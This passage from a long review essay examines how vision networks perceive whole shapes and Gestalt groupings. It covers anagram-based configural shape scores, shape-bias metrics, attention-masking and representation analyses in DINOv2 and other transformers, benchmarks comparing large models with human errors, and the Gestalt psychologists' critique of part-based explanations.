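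Doshi and colleagues attribute the high scores mainly to training. DINOv2 learns by making its output for a small crop of an image match a second network's output for a larger crop, which rewards it for relating a part to the whole. Training on captions may have a similar effect because captions describe the entire picture. This explanation is plausible, but the networks also differ in the kind and amount of data they learned from. More data alone does not seem to be enough, because the convolutional networks in the comparison that were trained on about a billion images were not among the highest scorers.

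Architecture also matters. Attention alone does not use the positions of patches, so a transformer needs a way to encode them. The standard ViT-B/16 learns a separate code for each position. Doshi and colleagues compared it with five versions, also trained on labels, that encode the positions of patches relative to one another. One scored 38.89%, and the four that use rotary position embedding scored between 48.61% and 52.77%. Networks trained on labels can therefore score moderately high. The comparison isolates the effect of position encoding only if the networks had otherwise similar training.

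With 72 pairs, each pair is worth 1.4 percentage points, so two networks scoring 51.38% and 52.77% differ by only one pair. To check whether the scores were stable, Doshi and colleagues made 1,440 new pairs and retested all 86 networks. The correlation between the old and new scores was 0.99.

### Can a network solve the anagrams locally?

Rearranging the pieces creates new details where their edges meet. A network might recognise the elephant from these seams without using its overall shape. The BagNets help check this because their small squares can cover a seam but not much else. They recognised at most 5.5% of pairs.

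The BagNets rule out a solution based on very small details, but a network could still solve the task without using the whole object. Each piece is 64 pixels wide, almost twice the 33-pixel width of the largest BagNet's squares. If three or four neighbouring pieces form an elephant's head, a network could identify the animal from the head and ignore where the legs are. A high score therefore shows sensitivity to arrangement over distances of more than about 33 pixels, but not necessarily across the whole animal.

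The paper also mentions rotating the pieces, although its formula only moves them. If the program did rotate some, the two images would differ somewhat in local detail, because turning a piece by 90 degrees makes its vertical edges horizontal. The BagNets' low scores suggest this difference would not help a network much.

A low score is harder to interpret, because the network must recognise two unusual paintings. A network that recognised each image half the time, with independent errors, would get both right in 25% of pairs, close to the standard ViT-B/16's score. A network insensitive to arrangement could give both images in each pair the same label. It could then also be right on half the images, but it would score zero. Accuracy on single images would help to separate difficulty with the painting style from difficulty with arrangement. Doshi and colleagues don't give this accuracy, but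 they report that even low-scoring networks can recognise single anagram images, which suggests that the black paint is not the main obstacle.

How a picture is rendered can affect recognition. *Semantic Apertures* (2026) describes images that combine the spatial structure of one object with the appearance of unrelated content. It built these images in stages, and recognition fell substantially at the stage that added heavy fog and changed the contrast. A network may therefore fail on an artificial image for reasons other than insensitivity to shape.

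The anagrams also cover only nine kinds of animal, and only arrangements that the diffusion model can render convincingly. They may not capture ways of using arrangement that matter for recognising tools, buildings or scenes, and they do not test Gestalt grouping.

Large general-purpose models can solve at least some simpler arrangement tasks. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026), Claude and GPT-5.5 searched displays of Ts and Ls, which consist of the same two strokes in different positions. Claude made no errors, and GPT-5.5's accuracy fell only to 96% with 32 letters. But telling a T from an L requires relating only two strokes that touch, so success on this task is weak evidence that a model can recognise an animal from sixteen pieces.

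### Why shape bias measures something else

It might seem that the pictures with conflicting shape and texture had already measured the use of shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the usual formula:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

N_shape is the number of pictures that the network labels by shape, and N_texture is the number it labels by texture. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that the formula leaves out all other answers. The standard set has 1,200 pictures. If a network labels 30 by shape, 10 by texture and the other 1,160 by neither, its shape bias is 30/(30 + 10) = 75%, even though it recognised the shape in only 2.5% of the pictures.

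The formula also measures one cue against the other, so a network can raise its shape bias by getting worse at using texture. Doshi and colleagues used a corrected version that takes overall accuracy into account:

corrected shape bias = √( N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture) ) × √( N_shape / N_total )

The same network would score only about 0.14 on this measure. The correction accounts for irrelevant answers, but a high value doesn't show that the network used the whole shape, since a distinctive part of the outline may be enough. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* shows pictures in which the supposed texture contains recognisable outlines from its source, so a network that gives the "texture" answer may have used shape.

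Across the 86 networks, corrected shape bias and the Configural Shape Score had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. The two measures differ most clearly for networks designed to rely less on texture. One method trains a network on photographs repainted in random styles, so that texture no longer predicts the label. Another trains it to resist adversarial examples, and a third keeps only the most active units in each layer. All three methods raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on the Configural Shape Score.

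Doshi and colleagues also changed the pictures without changing the networks. They removed the conflicting texture from the background, leaving it only inside the object. The shape available to the networks was the same, but their measured shape bias rose substantially, by about as much as it did after training on repainted photographs. In a ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs, maps of the image areas that most affected its answer still tended to highlight small, richly textured fragments. These findings suggest that much of the apparent gain in shape bias comes from weakening texture.

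The anagram score was also the better predictor of four other properties of the networks.

| Property | Correlation with Configural Shape Score | Correlation with corrected shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on noisy images | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Reliance on the object more than the background | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Reliance on the phase of an image's waves | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Range of spatial frequencies needed for recognition | 0.83 | 0.55 |

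These correlations do not show that using arrangement makes a network more robust, because networks with better training may do well on several tests at once. The 86 networks are also far from independent. Eight are versions of DINOv2, for example, and ten are versions of ResNet-50 that differ in the strength of their adversarial training. The statistical test comparing the two sets of correlations treated all 86 as independent, so it probably overstates how certain the difference is.

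### Limiting attention to near or far patches

A transformer's image patches can exchange information only through attention, so researchers can block exchanges over particular distances and measure how the anagram score changes. Doshi and colleagues did this in DINOv2-B/14, which divides an image into 256 patches, each 14 pixels wide.

The researchers altered one layer at a time so that each patch could attend either only to patches within one or two steps, counted horizontally and vertically, or only to patches farther away. In both conditions, the class token, which summarises the whole image for classification, could attend to every patch. They then measured how much the class token changed and how many anagram pairs the network still recognised.

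When patches could attend only to their neighbours, the class token changed greatly and the anagram score fell sharply. The damage was greatest in the middle layers. When patches could attend only to distant patches, hardly anything changed. The supervised ViT-B/16, which had a much lower anagram score, depended less on distant patches.

Doshi and colleagues propose that early layers process each patch fairly locally, middle layers reinterpret it using information from elsewhere in the image, and late layers combine the results. In large networks, other layers may compensate for a change to just one, so the researchers also blocked exchanges between distant patches in every layer before a chosen point, or in every layer after it, in four sizes of DINOv2. The final class token changed most steeply as the block extended through the middle layers. This agrees with the first experiment, but a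 change in the class token is not a direct measure of whether the model recognises anagrams.

The near and far conditions remove very different numbers of patches. Only 13 patches lie within two steps of a patch in the middle of the image, including the patch itself. Limiting its attention to near patches therefore removes 243 of the 256, while limiting it to far patches removes only 13. Some of the damage in the near condition could come from losing 95% of the patches, regardless of their position. A fairer control would let each patch attend to 13 patches chosen at random from the whole image. The supervised network lost a similar share of its patches with less effect on its class token, so the number removed cannot be the whole explanation.

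"Far" also covers quite short distances. A patch three steps away is at a distance of 42 pixels, which can be inside the same 64-pixel piece of the anagram. The experiment shows that DINOv2 needs exchanges between patches more than two steps apart, but not that these exchanges have to reach across the whole animal.

Masking also gives the network's later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. Attention distributes a fixed total weight among the patches, so when most are masked, the rest receive far more weight than usual. A fall in the score might therefore reflect general disruption as well as the loss of particular information. Disabling the rest of a network to test a circuit carries the same risk.

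### Shared pieces or shared category

Doshi and colleagues avoid this problem in another analysis, which leaves the network intact. They compare how similarly a network represents two images that share their pieces and two images that share a category. They used three kinds of image pairs, with 60 pairs of each kind.

| Example of a pair | Pieces | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A wolf and an elephant from the same anagram | Same | Different |
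| A wolf and an elephant from different anagrams | Different | Different |
| Two wolves from different anagrams | Different | Same |

The influence of the pieces is how much more similar the wolf and elephant are when they come from the same anagram than when they come from different anagrams. The influence of the category is how much more similar two images of the same animal are than two images of different animals, when all the images come from different anagrams. Suppose the similarities in the table's order were 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5. Sharing pieces would then add 0.3 to the similarity and sharing a category would add 0.1, so the network would represent the images more by their pieces than by the animal they form.

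In the early layers of EVA-CLIP G/14, images with the same pieces had the most similar representations. Just past the middle of the network, the representations of images of the same animal began to grow more similar, and by the last layers, sharing pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, images with the same pieces had the most similar representations through the last layer, and sharing a category had only a slight effect.

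Across all the networks, a higher anagram score went with a stronger influence of category in the last layer (a correlation of 0.80) and a weaker influence of pieces (−0.70). Some of this is unavoidable, because a classifier that labels the wolf and the elephant correctly must separate them by its output. The correlations within the DINOv2 family, 0.94 and −0.86, are more informative because these networks learned without labels, so their training did not directly reward grouping images by category. However, the family includes only a few closely related networks. The layer-by-layer results are better evidence about the process and, like the masking experiments, place the change around the middle of the network.

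### Keeping track of position

Knowing that the middle layers matter still leaves open what they do. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026), also from researchers at Harvard, tries to answer this by separating what a patch contains from where it is. It writes the activations f for the patch at position p in image x as a sum:

f(p, x) = m + pos(p) + con(p, x)

Here m is the average over all positions and images. The position part, pos(p), is the average at position p minus m, and the content part, con(p, x), is whatever remains for this image. Suppose one of a patch's numbers is 9, its average at this position is 5, and its average over all positions and images is 3. The position part is then 5 − 3 = 2, and the content part is 9 − 5 = 4.

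The researchers calculated these parts from 5,000 ImageNet photographs for a version of DINOv2-B/14 and a supervised ViT-B/16. In DINOv2, the position parts kept the two-dimensional grid layout of the patches through all 12 layers. In the supervised network, they had collapsed almost into a line by layer 5. If positions lie along a line, the network can't easily distinguish "above" from "to the left", which would make it harder to relate an animal's head to its legs.

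A patch's content stayed quite similar from early to late layers in the supervised network but changed steadily in DINOv2. The researchers suggest that the supervised network slightly sharpens its representation of an eye, while DINOv2 comes to represent the eye as part of a face. They also divided attention into exchanges that depend on content, position or both. Content mattered most in both networks, but DINOv2 had more exchanges that combined one patch's content with another's position.

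On this account, a network recognises wholes by accurately tracking where things are while using distant patches to update what each patch represents. This account fits the higher anagram scores of transformers with relative position encoding. But the evidence comes from just two networks, which differ in their training data and patch size as well as their training method. A change in the content part shows that the information changed, but doesn't show that it came to describe the whole object. The position part also includes some typical content, because it is an average over photographs, and sky, for example, usually appears at the top. A more direct test would be to flatten DINOv2's position parts into a line and see whether its anagram score falls.

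*Local to Contextually-Local Representations* (2025) comes closer to such a test. It reports that attention heads in networks with high anagram scores gradually shift from near to distant patches while the network refines its information about position. Some transformers use patches with little content, such as plain background, to store information about the whole image, and those patches then lose information about what was at their own position. Registers, which are a few extra lists of numbers added to the network, provide another place to store information about the whole image. The paper reports that registers directly improve holistic processing, which makes it more likely that accurate position information contributes to this ability rather than merely accompanying it.

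Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) bring these findings together in *When Models See Wholes*. They describe the middle layers as causally indispensable, because the anagram score collapses when they use masking to remove the influence of other patches there. This is good evidence that exchanging information between patches matters in those layers. The evidence that an intact map of positions also matters comes more from comparisons between networks, because the masking blocks these exchanges without targeting the map.

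### Changing one part of a face

Faces allow a simpler test of whether the representation of one part depends on the others. People find it much harder to recognise faces upside down. Psychologists call this the inversion effect and often interpret it as a sign that recognition depends on the whole face. *Holistic Face Processing Emerges Through Contextual Part Enrichment in Face-Trained Vision Transformers* (Saha, Konkle and Alvarez, 2026) reports the effect in four networks trained on faces, but not in three without this training.

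They then altered only the nose in a face and recorded how a transformer represented all the other patches. The pixels around the eyes and mouth had not changed, so any change in those patches' representations had to come from the new nose. In transformers trained on faces, this indirect change was enough to shift the network's representation of the person's identity, although it was much weaker when the face was upside down. It was not enough to do so in transformers trained on objects.

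This experiment changes the image and leaves attention intact, so it avoids the unfamiliar internal conditions that masking creates. It also measures directly how one part influences the others, whereas the anagram score measures sensitivity to arrangement only indirectly, through the final labels. The difference between face-trained and object-trained transformers suggests that the architecture makes such influence possible but training determines how much a network uses it. The study included only seven networks, and only some were transformers, so it is uncertain how general the difference is.

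## Gestalt grouping and illusory figures in vision models

Experiments with rearranged animals and altered faces test whether a network uses the arrangement of an object's visible parts. Gestalt grouping is the more basic process by which people see separate elements as belonging together. People do this so readily that they see figures whose outlines are mostly missing. Several teams have tested vision models for the same tendency and reached conflicting conclusions, partly because they measured different things.

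### The principles and their figures

Max Wertheimer, Kurt Koffka and Wolfgang Köhler founded Gestalt psychology in Germany in the early twentieth century. Simple drawings illustrate its main principles. If a row of identical squares has alternating narrow and wide gaps, people see pairs of squares (proximity). If the squares are evenly spaced but every second pair is red, people group them by colour (similarity). Where two dotted lines cross, people see two crossing lines rather than two bent lines that touch (continuity). *Data-Induced Groupings and How To Find Them* (2026) gives the everyday example of points that line up in a chart.

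Closure makes a circle drawn with gaps still look like a circle. *Investigating the Gestalt Principle of Closure in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) distinguishes joining separate dots or lines into an outline from amodal completion, in which people perceive a partly covered shape as continuing behind whatever covers it.

The best-known closure figure is the Kanizsa triangle. It consists of three black discs, each with a wedge cut out, placed so that the wedges form the corners of a triangle. People see a white triangle on top of the discs, with edges that run across blank paper. Rotating each disc so that the wedges no longer line up makes the triangle disappear. This makes the figure a useful test, because the rotation changes only the relation between the pieces.

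People also have to decide which side of an edge is the object and which is background, a process called figure-ground organisation. In a famous drawing, the same two edges can outline a vase or two faces in profile. People tend to see convex regions, which bulge outwards, as the object.

### Three things that researchers measure

The simplest measure of grouping in a model is whether the model gives the correct answer, such as naming a hidden shape. A second is whether its activations are similar for things that people group together. A third is whether it makes mistakes on the same pictures as people.

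A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. It might identify a Kanizsa triangle from the three corners without representing any edges between them. Its activations might distinguish figure from background in a middle layer, but later layers might not use that distinction. A model that was always right would share none of people's errors. None of the three measures identifies which components do the grouping, so finding them takes separate experiments.

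### Early tests of closure and grouping

In 2018 Nicholas Baker and colleagues trained a new output unit on AlexNet to distinguish fat rectangles from thin ones. It also worked on illusory rectangles, for which only fragments at the corners were visible. The researchers then added random noise to the pictures and calculated which pixels affected the answer. Noise along the invisible edges affects people's answers but did not affect the network's, and Baker and colleagues concluded that such networks do not perceive illusory contours.

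Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, replied that this test looked for the missing edges in the image, whereas any filling-in would happen in the network's internal activations. They compared three kinds of picture: a complete triangle c, three corner fragments a that line up as a triangle, and three disordered fragments d. Their closure score is

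C = s( f(a), f(c) ) − s( f(d), f(c) )

Here f gives the activations of one layer, and s is the cosine similarity between two images' activations, which compares their pattern and ignores their overall strength. If the aligned fragments had a similarity of 0.8 to the complete triangle and the disordered ones 0.6, the score would be 0.2. The triangle always had a different orientation and position from the fragments, so that overlapping pixels could not produce the result.

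In a later version of InceptionV1, closure increased with the length of the visible edges, as it does in people. Networks of the same design showed no closure when Kim and colleagues trained them on random noise or on photographs with shuffled pixels. An untrained network showed a weaker but measurable effect, as did one trained on photographs with random labels. Natural images therefore account for much of the effect, but some comes from the convolutional design.

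A network can get a positive score without filling in anything. If it detected only three corners pointing the right way, it would still represent the aligned fragments as more like a triangle. The researchers found closure in each of the last eleven layers they examined, but did not look for the units responsible.

In *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks*, Biscione and Bowers (2022) used a different measure, based on how quickly people find the odd one out among four panels. For example, three panels might contain a line sloping one way and the fourth a line sloping the other way. Adding the same corner to every panel turns some of the lines into triangles, and people then find the odd panel much faster. Since the corner is the same in every panel, only its relation to the line can help. With dots, people were 0.38 seconds faster when an added dot introduced a difference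 in proximity, and 0.36 seconds faster when added dots made a straight line in one panel.

For each of 16 networks, Biscione and Bowers measured the distance between the activations for two pictures, with and without an added element. A positive effect meant the addition made the pictures easier to tell apart. At the output layer, all the convolutional networks trained on labels had positive effects for proximity and straight lines, and half also had them for orientation. Vision transformers were consistently sensitive only to proximity. Three of the four self-supervised networks, which learned without labels, had the opposite effect to people.

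More complex figures gave less human-like results. People benefit strongly from the added element in five sets of line drawings. Three of these sets produced a positive effect in every network trained on labels, but the other two did so in only three networks. In the middle layers of nearly all the networks, the added elements made the pictures harder to tell apart. Biscione and Bowers see this as a clear difference from human vision, in which grouping is thought to come before recognition and assist it.

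This seems to contradict the closure effect that Kim and colleagues found before the output layer, but the two tests use different comparisons. Kim and colleagues compared aligned and disordered fragments, which contain the same amount of drawing. Biscione and Bowers compared pictures with and without an extra element, and adding the same element to two pictures may make their activations more alike even if the network also represents the new relation. When they switched to cosine similarity, the effects at the output layer shrank and some reversed. Their result is good evidence that networks do not gain the advantage that people do, but weaker evidence that the middle layers contain no information about grouping. They compared whole layers and did not identify individual units.

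### The disagreement over self-supervised models

Two papers from 2025 reached nearly opposite conclusions about networks that learn without labels. In *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden patches of an image. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and displayed the results as coloured maps.

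In certain attention heads of a vision transformer, the map separated a Kanizsa triangle from its background only when the discs lined up. Activations were similar on the dots of a dotted curve and in the gaps between them. Nearby squares also had similar activations, and the activations for convex shapes tended to fall on the same side of the scale as those for objects in photographs. Attention is not necessary for this kind of figure-ground separation, because ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, also separated objects from backgrounds across 1,495 photographs when its training included masked reconstruction.

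The coloured maps are suggestive, but they come from a small number of figures and, for the Kanizsa triangle, from selected heads. The paper's numerical test, DiSRT, instead measures sensitivity to the long-range arrangement of an image. It presents a photograph with two synthetic versions that keep its local textures but scramble that arrangement. The model's choice is the image whose activations differ most from those of the other two. Thirty-two people did the same task in 16,800 trials, with the images visible for 0.8 seconds.

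Most networks trained on labels did worse than people. Masked autoencoders and CLIP models did much better, and some of them exceeded the human score. Further training on labels lowered their scores. In one ConvNeXt model, keeping only the most active 20% of units raised the score from 69.8 to 94.6.

A model could pass DiSRT without noticing the arrangement, because the two altered images are synthetic and the third is a photograph. To save time, the researchers generated the synthetic images from random noise in ten steps instead of their usual 100, so these images may share leftover noise or other local flaws. Some early attention heads in label-trained transformers scored close to 100%. This could mean that the models register arrangement early and later discard it, but local flaws would produce the same result. Li and colleagues say that DiSRT does not directly test Gestalt laws and that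 their evidence is correlational.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025), in *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, found little grouping beyond closure. They trained small vision transformers with DINO, the forerunner of DINOv2, on either photographs or abstract patterns generated by code. They then measured how well the main directions in the network's activations matched the way people divide up figures illustrating seven Gestalt principles. The scores below are the percentages of variation explained for five of these principles.

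| Network or baseline | Closure | Kanizsa figures | Continuity | Proximity | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 53.1 | 21.7 | 6.3 | 24.4 | 4.9 |
| Trained on photographs of places | 29.0 | 12.7 | 17.3 | 47.1 | 3.1 |
| Untrained network | 0.9 | 1.0 | 13.3 | 4.3 | 21.9 |
| Pixel colours alone | 1.2 | 0.0 | 28.5 | 28.9 | 73.4 |

The results are less uniform than Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest. Training clearly improves the match for Kanizsa figures and closure, although the match remains poor. The network trained on places also scores higher than both baselines on proximity. For continuity and similarity, however, the pixel colours match human grouping better than either network trained on photographs does. For comparison, the ImageNet network scored 63.7 on ordinary photographs.

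The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions do. The papers used similar figures but tested networks that were trained differently. A masked autoencoder is trained to predict the missing parts of an image from the parts around them, which is close to what closure and continuity require. A DINO network is trained to give similar outputs for different crops of the same image. In Li and colleagues' test, DINOv2 scored well below masked autoencoders and CLIP, and the DINO networks in Biscione and Bowers's study were among those that showed the opposite of the effect seen in people.

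A search for suitable heads may also succeed where a test of the main directions fails, because a few heads can separate a figure from its background even if most of the network's activations vary for other reasons. The most direct way to settle the disagreement would be to apply the same numerical measure to the same figures in both kinds of network. Neither paper includes this comparison, or an experiment that alters individual heads to test whether they cause the grouping.

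### Completing hidden parts of a figure

Researchers can also test a masked autoencoder by hiding part of a figure and looking at what the model draws there. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, used this approach to follow up the 2025 paper, which has several of the same authors. They hid one dot in a symmetrical pattern and moved its distant partner up or down. In the examples they show, the reconstructed dot moved too, although nothing near the hidden region had changed. It became fainter when they disrupted the symmetry of the other dots.

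One experiment tested whether the structure of the training images matters. One copy of the network was trained further on 100,000 photographs, and a second copy on altered versions that kept some texture and coarse form but broke up the objects. Across 20 Kanizsa-type figures with straight or curved edges, the first copy's completed edges scored 0.516 for agreement with the expected outline, where 1 is perfect, and the second copy's scored 0.263.

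Another test showed that less distinct edges cannot fully explain the second copy's results. The researchers hid one arm of a cross, so that continuing the nearby edge would give a straight side, while making the figure symmetrical would give a fourth arm. The original network and the copy trained on photographs favoured the arm. The second copy drew almost exactly the straight side, with an error of 0.0074 compared with 0.2468 for the arm. It could still complete the figure, but it relied on local continuation. Each condition had only one training run, so the size of the difference may change if the experiment is repeated.

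### Accuracy and human errors in large models

More recent studies have tested large models that answer questions about images. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, August 2026) compared 45 models with published human data. Fifteen were image encoders (models that turn a picture into a list of numbers), including ResNet-50, DINOv2 and CLIP. The other 30 were foundation models that answered in text. Seven had public weights, and 23 were closed models from the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini families, up to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

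The models named 80 black silhouettes, counted colour groups in 40 scatterplots, and picked the odd one out among colours and among photographed objects. Only the silhouettes allowed the researchers to compare accuracy with human errors picture by picture. They used a measure called error consistency:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often the model and people are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is how often this would happen if their errors were unrelated. Suppose each is right on 80% of pictures. Then c_exp is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If c_obs is 0.84, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

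| Model | Silhouettes correct | Error consistency (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 0.372 |

Thirty-four models named more silhouettes correctly than people did, but only four of them were as consistent with people's errors as people were with one another: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5. Newer versions were not always more human-like, as the two Claude models show, although any one comparison based on 80 pictures is quite uncertain.

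Results on the colour task varied just as much. GPT-5.4 Pro agreed with people's choice of the odd colour 76.7% of the time, while Gemini 3.5 Flash agreed 31.9% of the time, below the 35% that a model could get by always choosing the same position. Most of the open models that answered in text also failed to beat 35%, although image encoders generally did beat it. A model that answers wrongly may therefore still have the information in its visual component but lose it before producing an answer.

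The tasks Athreya and Malladi chose limit what their study can show about Gestalt grouping. They treat silhouettes as a test of closure, but a filled silhouette has a complete outline with no gaps to close. Choosing the odd object among three photographs depends largely on knowing what the objects are. Their finding that accuracy and human-like errors can vary separately is well supported for silhouettes, but they did not test illusory contours or try to locate the components involved.

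### GestaltBench

*GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether models can recognise something that emerges only from the picture as a whole. Of its 3,613 images, 2,813 belong to 12 kinds of perceptual task and 800 are ordinary photographs of animals for comparison.

Eleven vision-language models recognised, on average, 78.39% of the ordinary animals but only 18.68% of the targets in the 12 tasks. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.7-Plus, GLM-5V-Turbo, Llama 4 Maverick, LLaVA-NeXT-110B and Mistral Large 3. GLM-5V-Turbo did best on the targets, at 29.69%. Seven people, who between them answered questions on a sample of 120 images, averaged 66.43%.

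| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Animal in sparse black and white patches | 88.2% | 71.4% |
| Mirrored text | 78.5% | 37.1% |
| Animal drawn with typed characters | 47.4% | 68.6% |
| Word hidden in a scene | 8.4% | 82.9% |
| Person in an abstract portrait | 7.9% | 57.1% |
| Animal hidden in a scene | 5.0% | 80.0% |

The average combines different abilities. Recognising an abstract portrait requires knowing the person, and a model may decline to name people. Several tasks require knowing Chinese idioms. The hidden words and animals are better evidence about grouping, because the model must organise parts of a scene into a second, larger shape. In one picture, white ornaments on a park bench form the word "Faith", and GLM-5V-Turbo described the ornaments but missed the word.

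Unclear instructions do not explain the gap. The prompts for hidden words said that parts of the scene formed letters and advised viewing it as if from a distance. In a separate test, Pu and colleagues named the target and asked participants to select every picture containing it from a grid. People solved 66.07% of these grids, while three models averaged 20.83%. The models succeeded only on the black and white patches.

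The human advantage may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers had removed pictures whose targets people could not recognise. Each human score in the table comes from only 35 answers. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap as large as the one between 8% and 83%.

The models also had to answer without tools, so they could not shrink or blur an image to bring out its overall shape. The scores measure what the models recognise directly, and an agent that can edit images might do better.

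Newer models did not always score higher. GPT-5.1 averaged 22.25% and GPT-5.5 averaged 15.57%, mainly because GPT-5.5 did much worse on animals drawn with typed characters. Gemini 3.5 Flash improved on Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 19.00% to 21.93%. The benchmark included no Claude models. By the time it appeared, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released newer models than those in either 2026 study, so the scores may not reflect the best current models. Pu and colleagues scored only the models' answers and did not examine their internal workings.

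### Attention heads that contribute to grouping

Three papers from 2026 did look for components. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) searched for attention heads that respond to continuity in seven vision transformers, including versions of DINO, DINOv2, CLIP and a masked autoencoder. In a picture of a coloured blob, they gradually moved one patch of the border out of line with its neighbours. For each head, they measured the attention from the neighbouring patches to the moving patch, and divided it by the attention when the patch was rotated so that the border no longer joined up.

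In every network, some heads, mostly in the first four layers, attended much more strongly when the border was continuous. The same heads tended to score highly for blobs, open curves and ImageNet objects, with an average correlation of 0.66 between the scores. Some of these networks were trained with DINO's method, which makes it more plausible that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' measure missed sensitivity to continuity confined to a few heads.

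To find out whether the networks use these heads, Tartaglini and Lepori trained a probe, a small program that predicts from two patches' activations whether they belong to the same blob. They then replaced the output of each of the five most sensitive heads with its average. The probe's accuracy fell more for intact blobs than for scrambled ones, and this difference was often larger than when they disabled random heads. The heads therefore contribute information about which patches belong together. But the probe also did far better than chance on scrambled blobs, so the networks must also use other cues, such as proximity.

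*Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (Arnold and Gröbner, 2026) examines BEiT's preference for convex shapes. BEiT fills in hidden image patches by choosing from a fixed set of visual codes. Arnold and Gröbner generated 10,000 dart shapes, which look like a triangle with a notch cut into one side, and hid the notch. BEiT usually filled it in to make a triangle. The researchers then calculated how much each attention head favoured the codes for a filled notch over those for an empty one.

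One attention head in BEiT's first layer pushed the model's predictions slightly but consistently towards filling the notch, and a later head pushed them the other way. When Arnold and Gröbner reduced the first head's output to 30% of its normal strength, the predictions shifted towards leaving the notch open. This is direct evidence that the head influences the result, but weaker evidence that it specialises in convexity, because every later layer depends on the first and the change could affect much else.

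The 2026 masked-autoencoder study by Li and colleagues also found attention heads in the decoder, which reconstructs the missing patches. Disabling them weakened contour completion in figures that had not been used to identify the heads. The most important heads varied between tasks and measures, so there is no evidence yet that a single set of heads is responsible for grouping in general.

These heads may be parts of circuits, but nobody has yet explained them in as much detail as curve detectors. The experiments also end at a probe's output or a completed picture, and none traces the grouped information through to an image classifier's label.

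## Can an analysis into parts explain perception of wholes?

Researchers look for grouping in single attention heads and for curve detection in single units. In both cases, they assume that explaining a network means finding its parts and working out what each one does. The Gestalt psychologists rejected the same assumption about human perception a century ago, and their argument also applies to some explanations of image classifiers.

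### The Gestalt objection

Wertheimer (1923), in *Laws of Organization in Perceptual Forms*, describes looking out of a window. In theory he might count 327 brightnesses and shades of colour, but he sees a house, trees and sky. If 120 of the shades belong to the house, he sees those together and cannot choose to see a group that mixes house with sky.

Koffka (1922), in *Perception*, names two assumptions he thought psychologists should give up. The "bundle-hypothesis" is that experience is a collection of separate elements. The "constancy-hypothesis" is that a given stimulus always produces the same sensation, whatever surrounds it. Anyone who offers a catalogue of feature visualisations as a full explanation of a network similarly assumes that the network's response to an image is a collection of detected features, and that each unit has the same meaning in every image.

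Koffka's own example is two grey squares side by side. He argues that people see a step in brightness from one to the other, rather than two separate greys. A plank is a step only when it is part of a staircase. Wolfgang Köhler had tested this idea on fowls, chimpanzees and a three-year-old child. He trained them to choose the lighter of two greys, then offered them that grey beside an even lighter one. If they had learned to link a particular grey with the reward, they should have chosen the familiar one, but in the vast majority of trials they chose the new, lighter grey.

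Christian von Ehrenfels had made an earlier and weaker version of the objection. According to Classics in the History of Psychology, an online archive, he held that a listener hears the notes of a melody plus an extra element, its form. This is why a tune remains the same tune in a new key, where the notes are different. Wertheimer thought that this still got the relation between parts and whole the wrong way round. In the English translation of his December 1924 Berlin lecture, printed as *Über Gestalttheorie* (1925), the theory's basic "formula" is that some wholes determine what happens in their parts. *Prägnanz in visual perception* gives the example of a note that sounds different depending on its role in the melody.

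If Wertheimer is right, the properties of the parts depend on the whole, so a list of parts with fixed properties cannot explain how we perceive the whole, even if we add an item for "form".

### Two patches

A very small example shows how much of this applies to a network. Suppose an image has room for two patches, and each patch is of type A or type B. With A on the left and B on the right, the image shows one object. In the order BA, it shows another. Let A_left be 1 if the left patch is an A and 0 otherwise, and let B_right be 1 if the right patch is a B. A "pair unit" could then compute

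u = max(0, A_left + B_right − 1)

| Image | Number of As | Number of Bs | A_left | B_right | Pair unit u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BA | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AA | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A rule that uses only the number of As and Bs cannot distinguish AB from BA, because both contain one of each. Someone could know exactly what excites the detectors for A and B and still be unable to say whether an image shows AB or BA. The Gestalt objection is correct about lists of parts that omit their arrangement.

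The pair unit separates the two objects using the same weighted sum and cut-off at zero as other units in a convolutional network. A similar unit could reproduce the choices of Köhler's animals. If the three greys have brightnesses of 3, 5 and 7, a unit that subtracts one square's brightness from the other's gives 2 for both the training pair and the new pair. The objection therefore applies to explanations that only list features, but not to those that include the relations between features.

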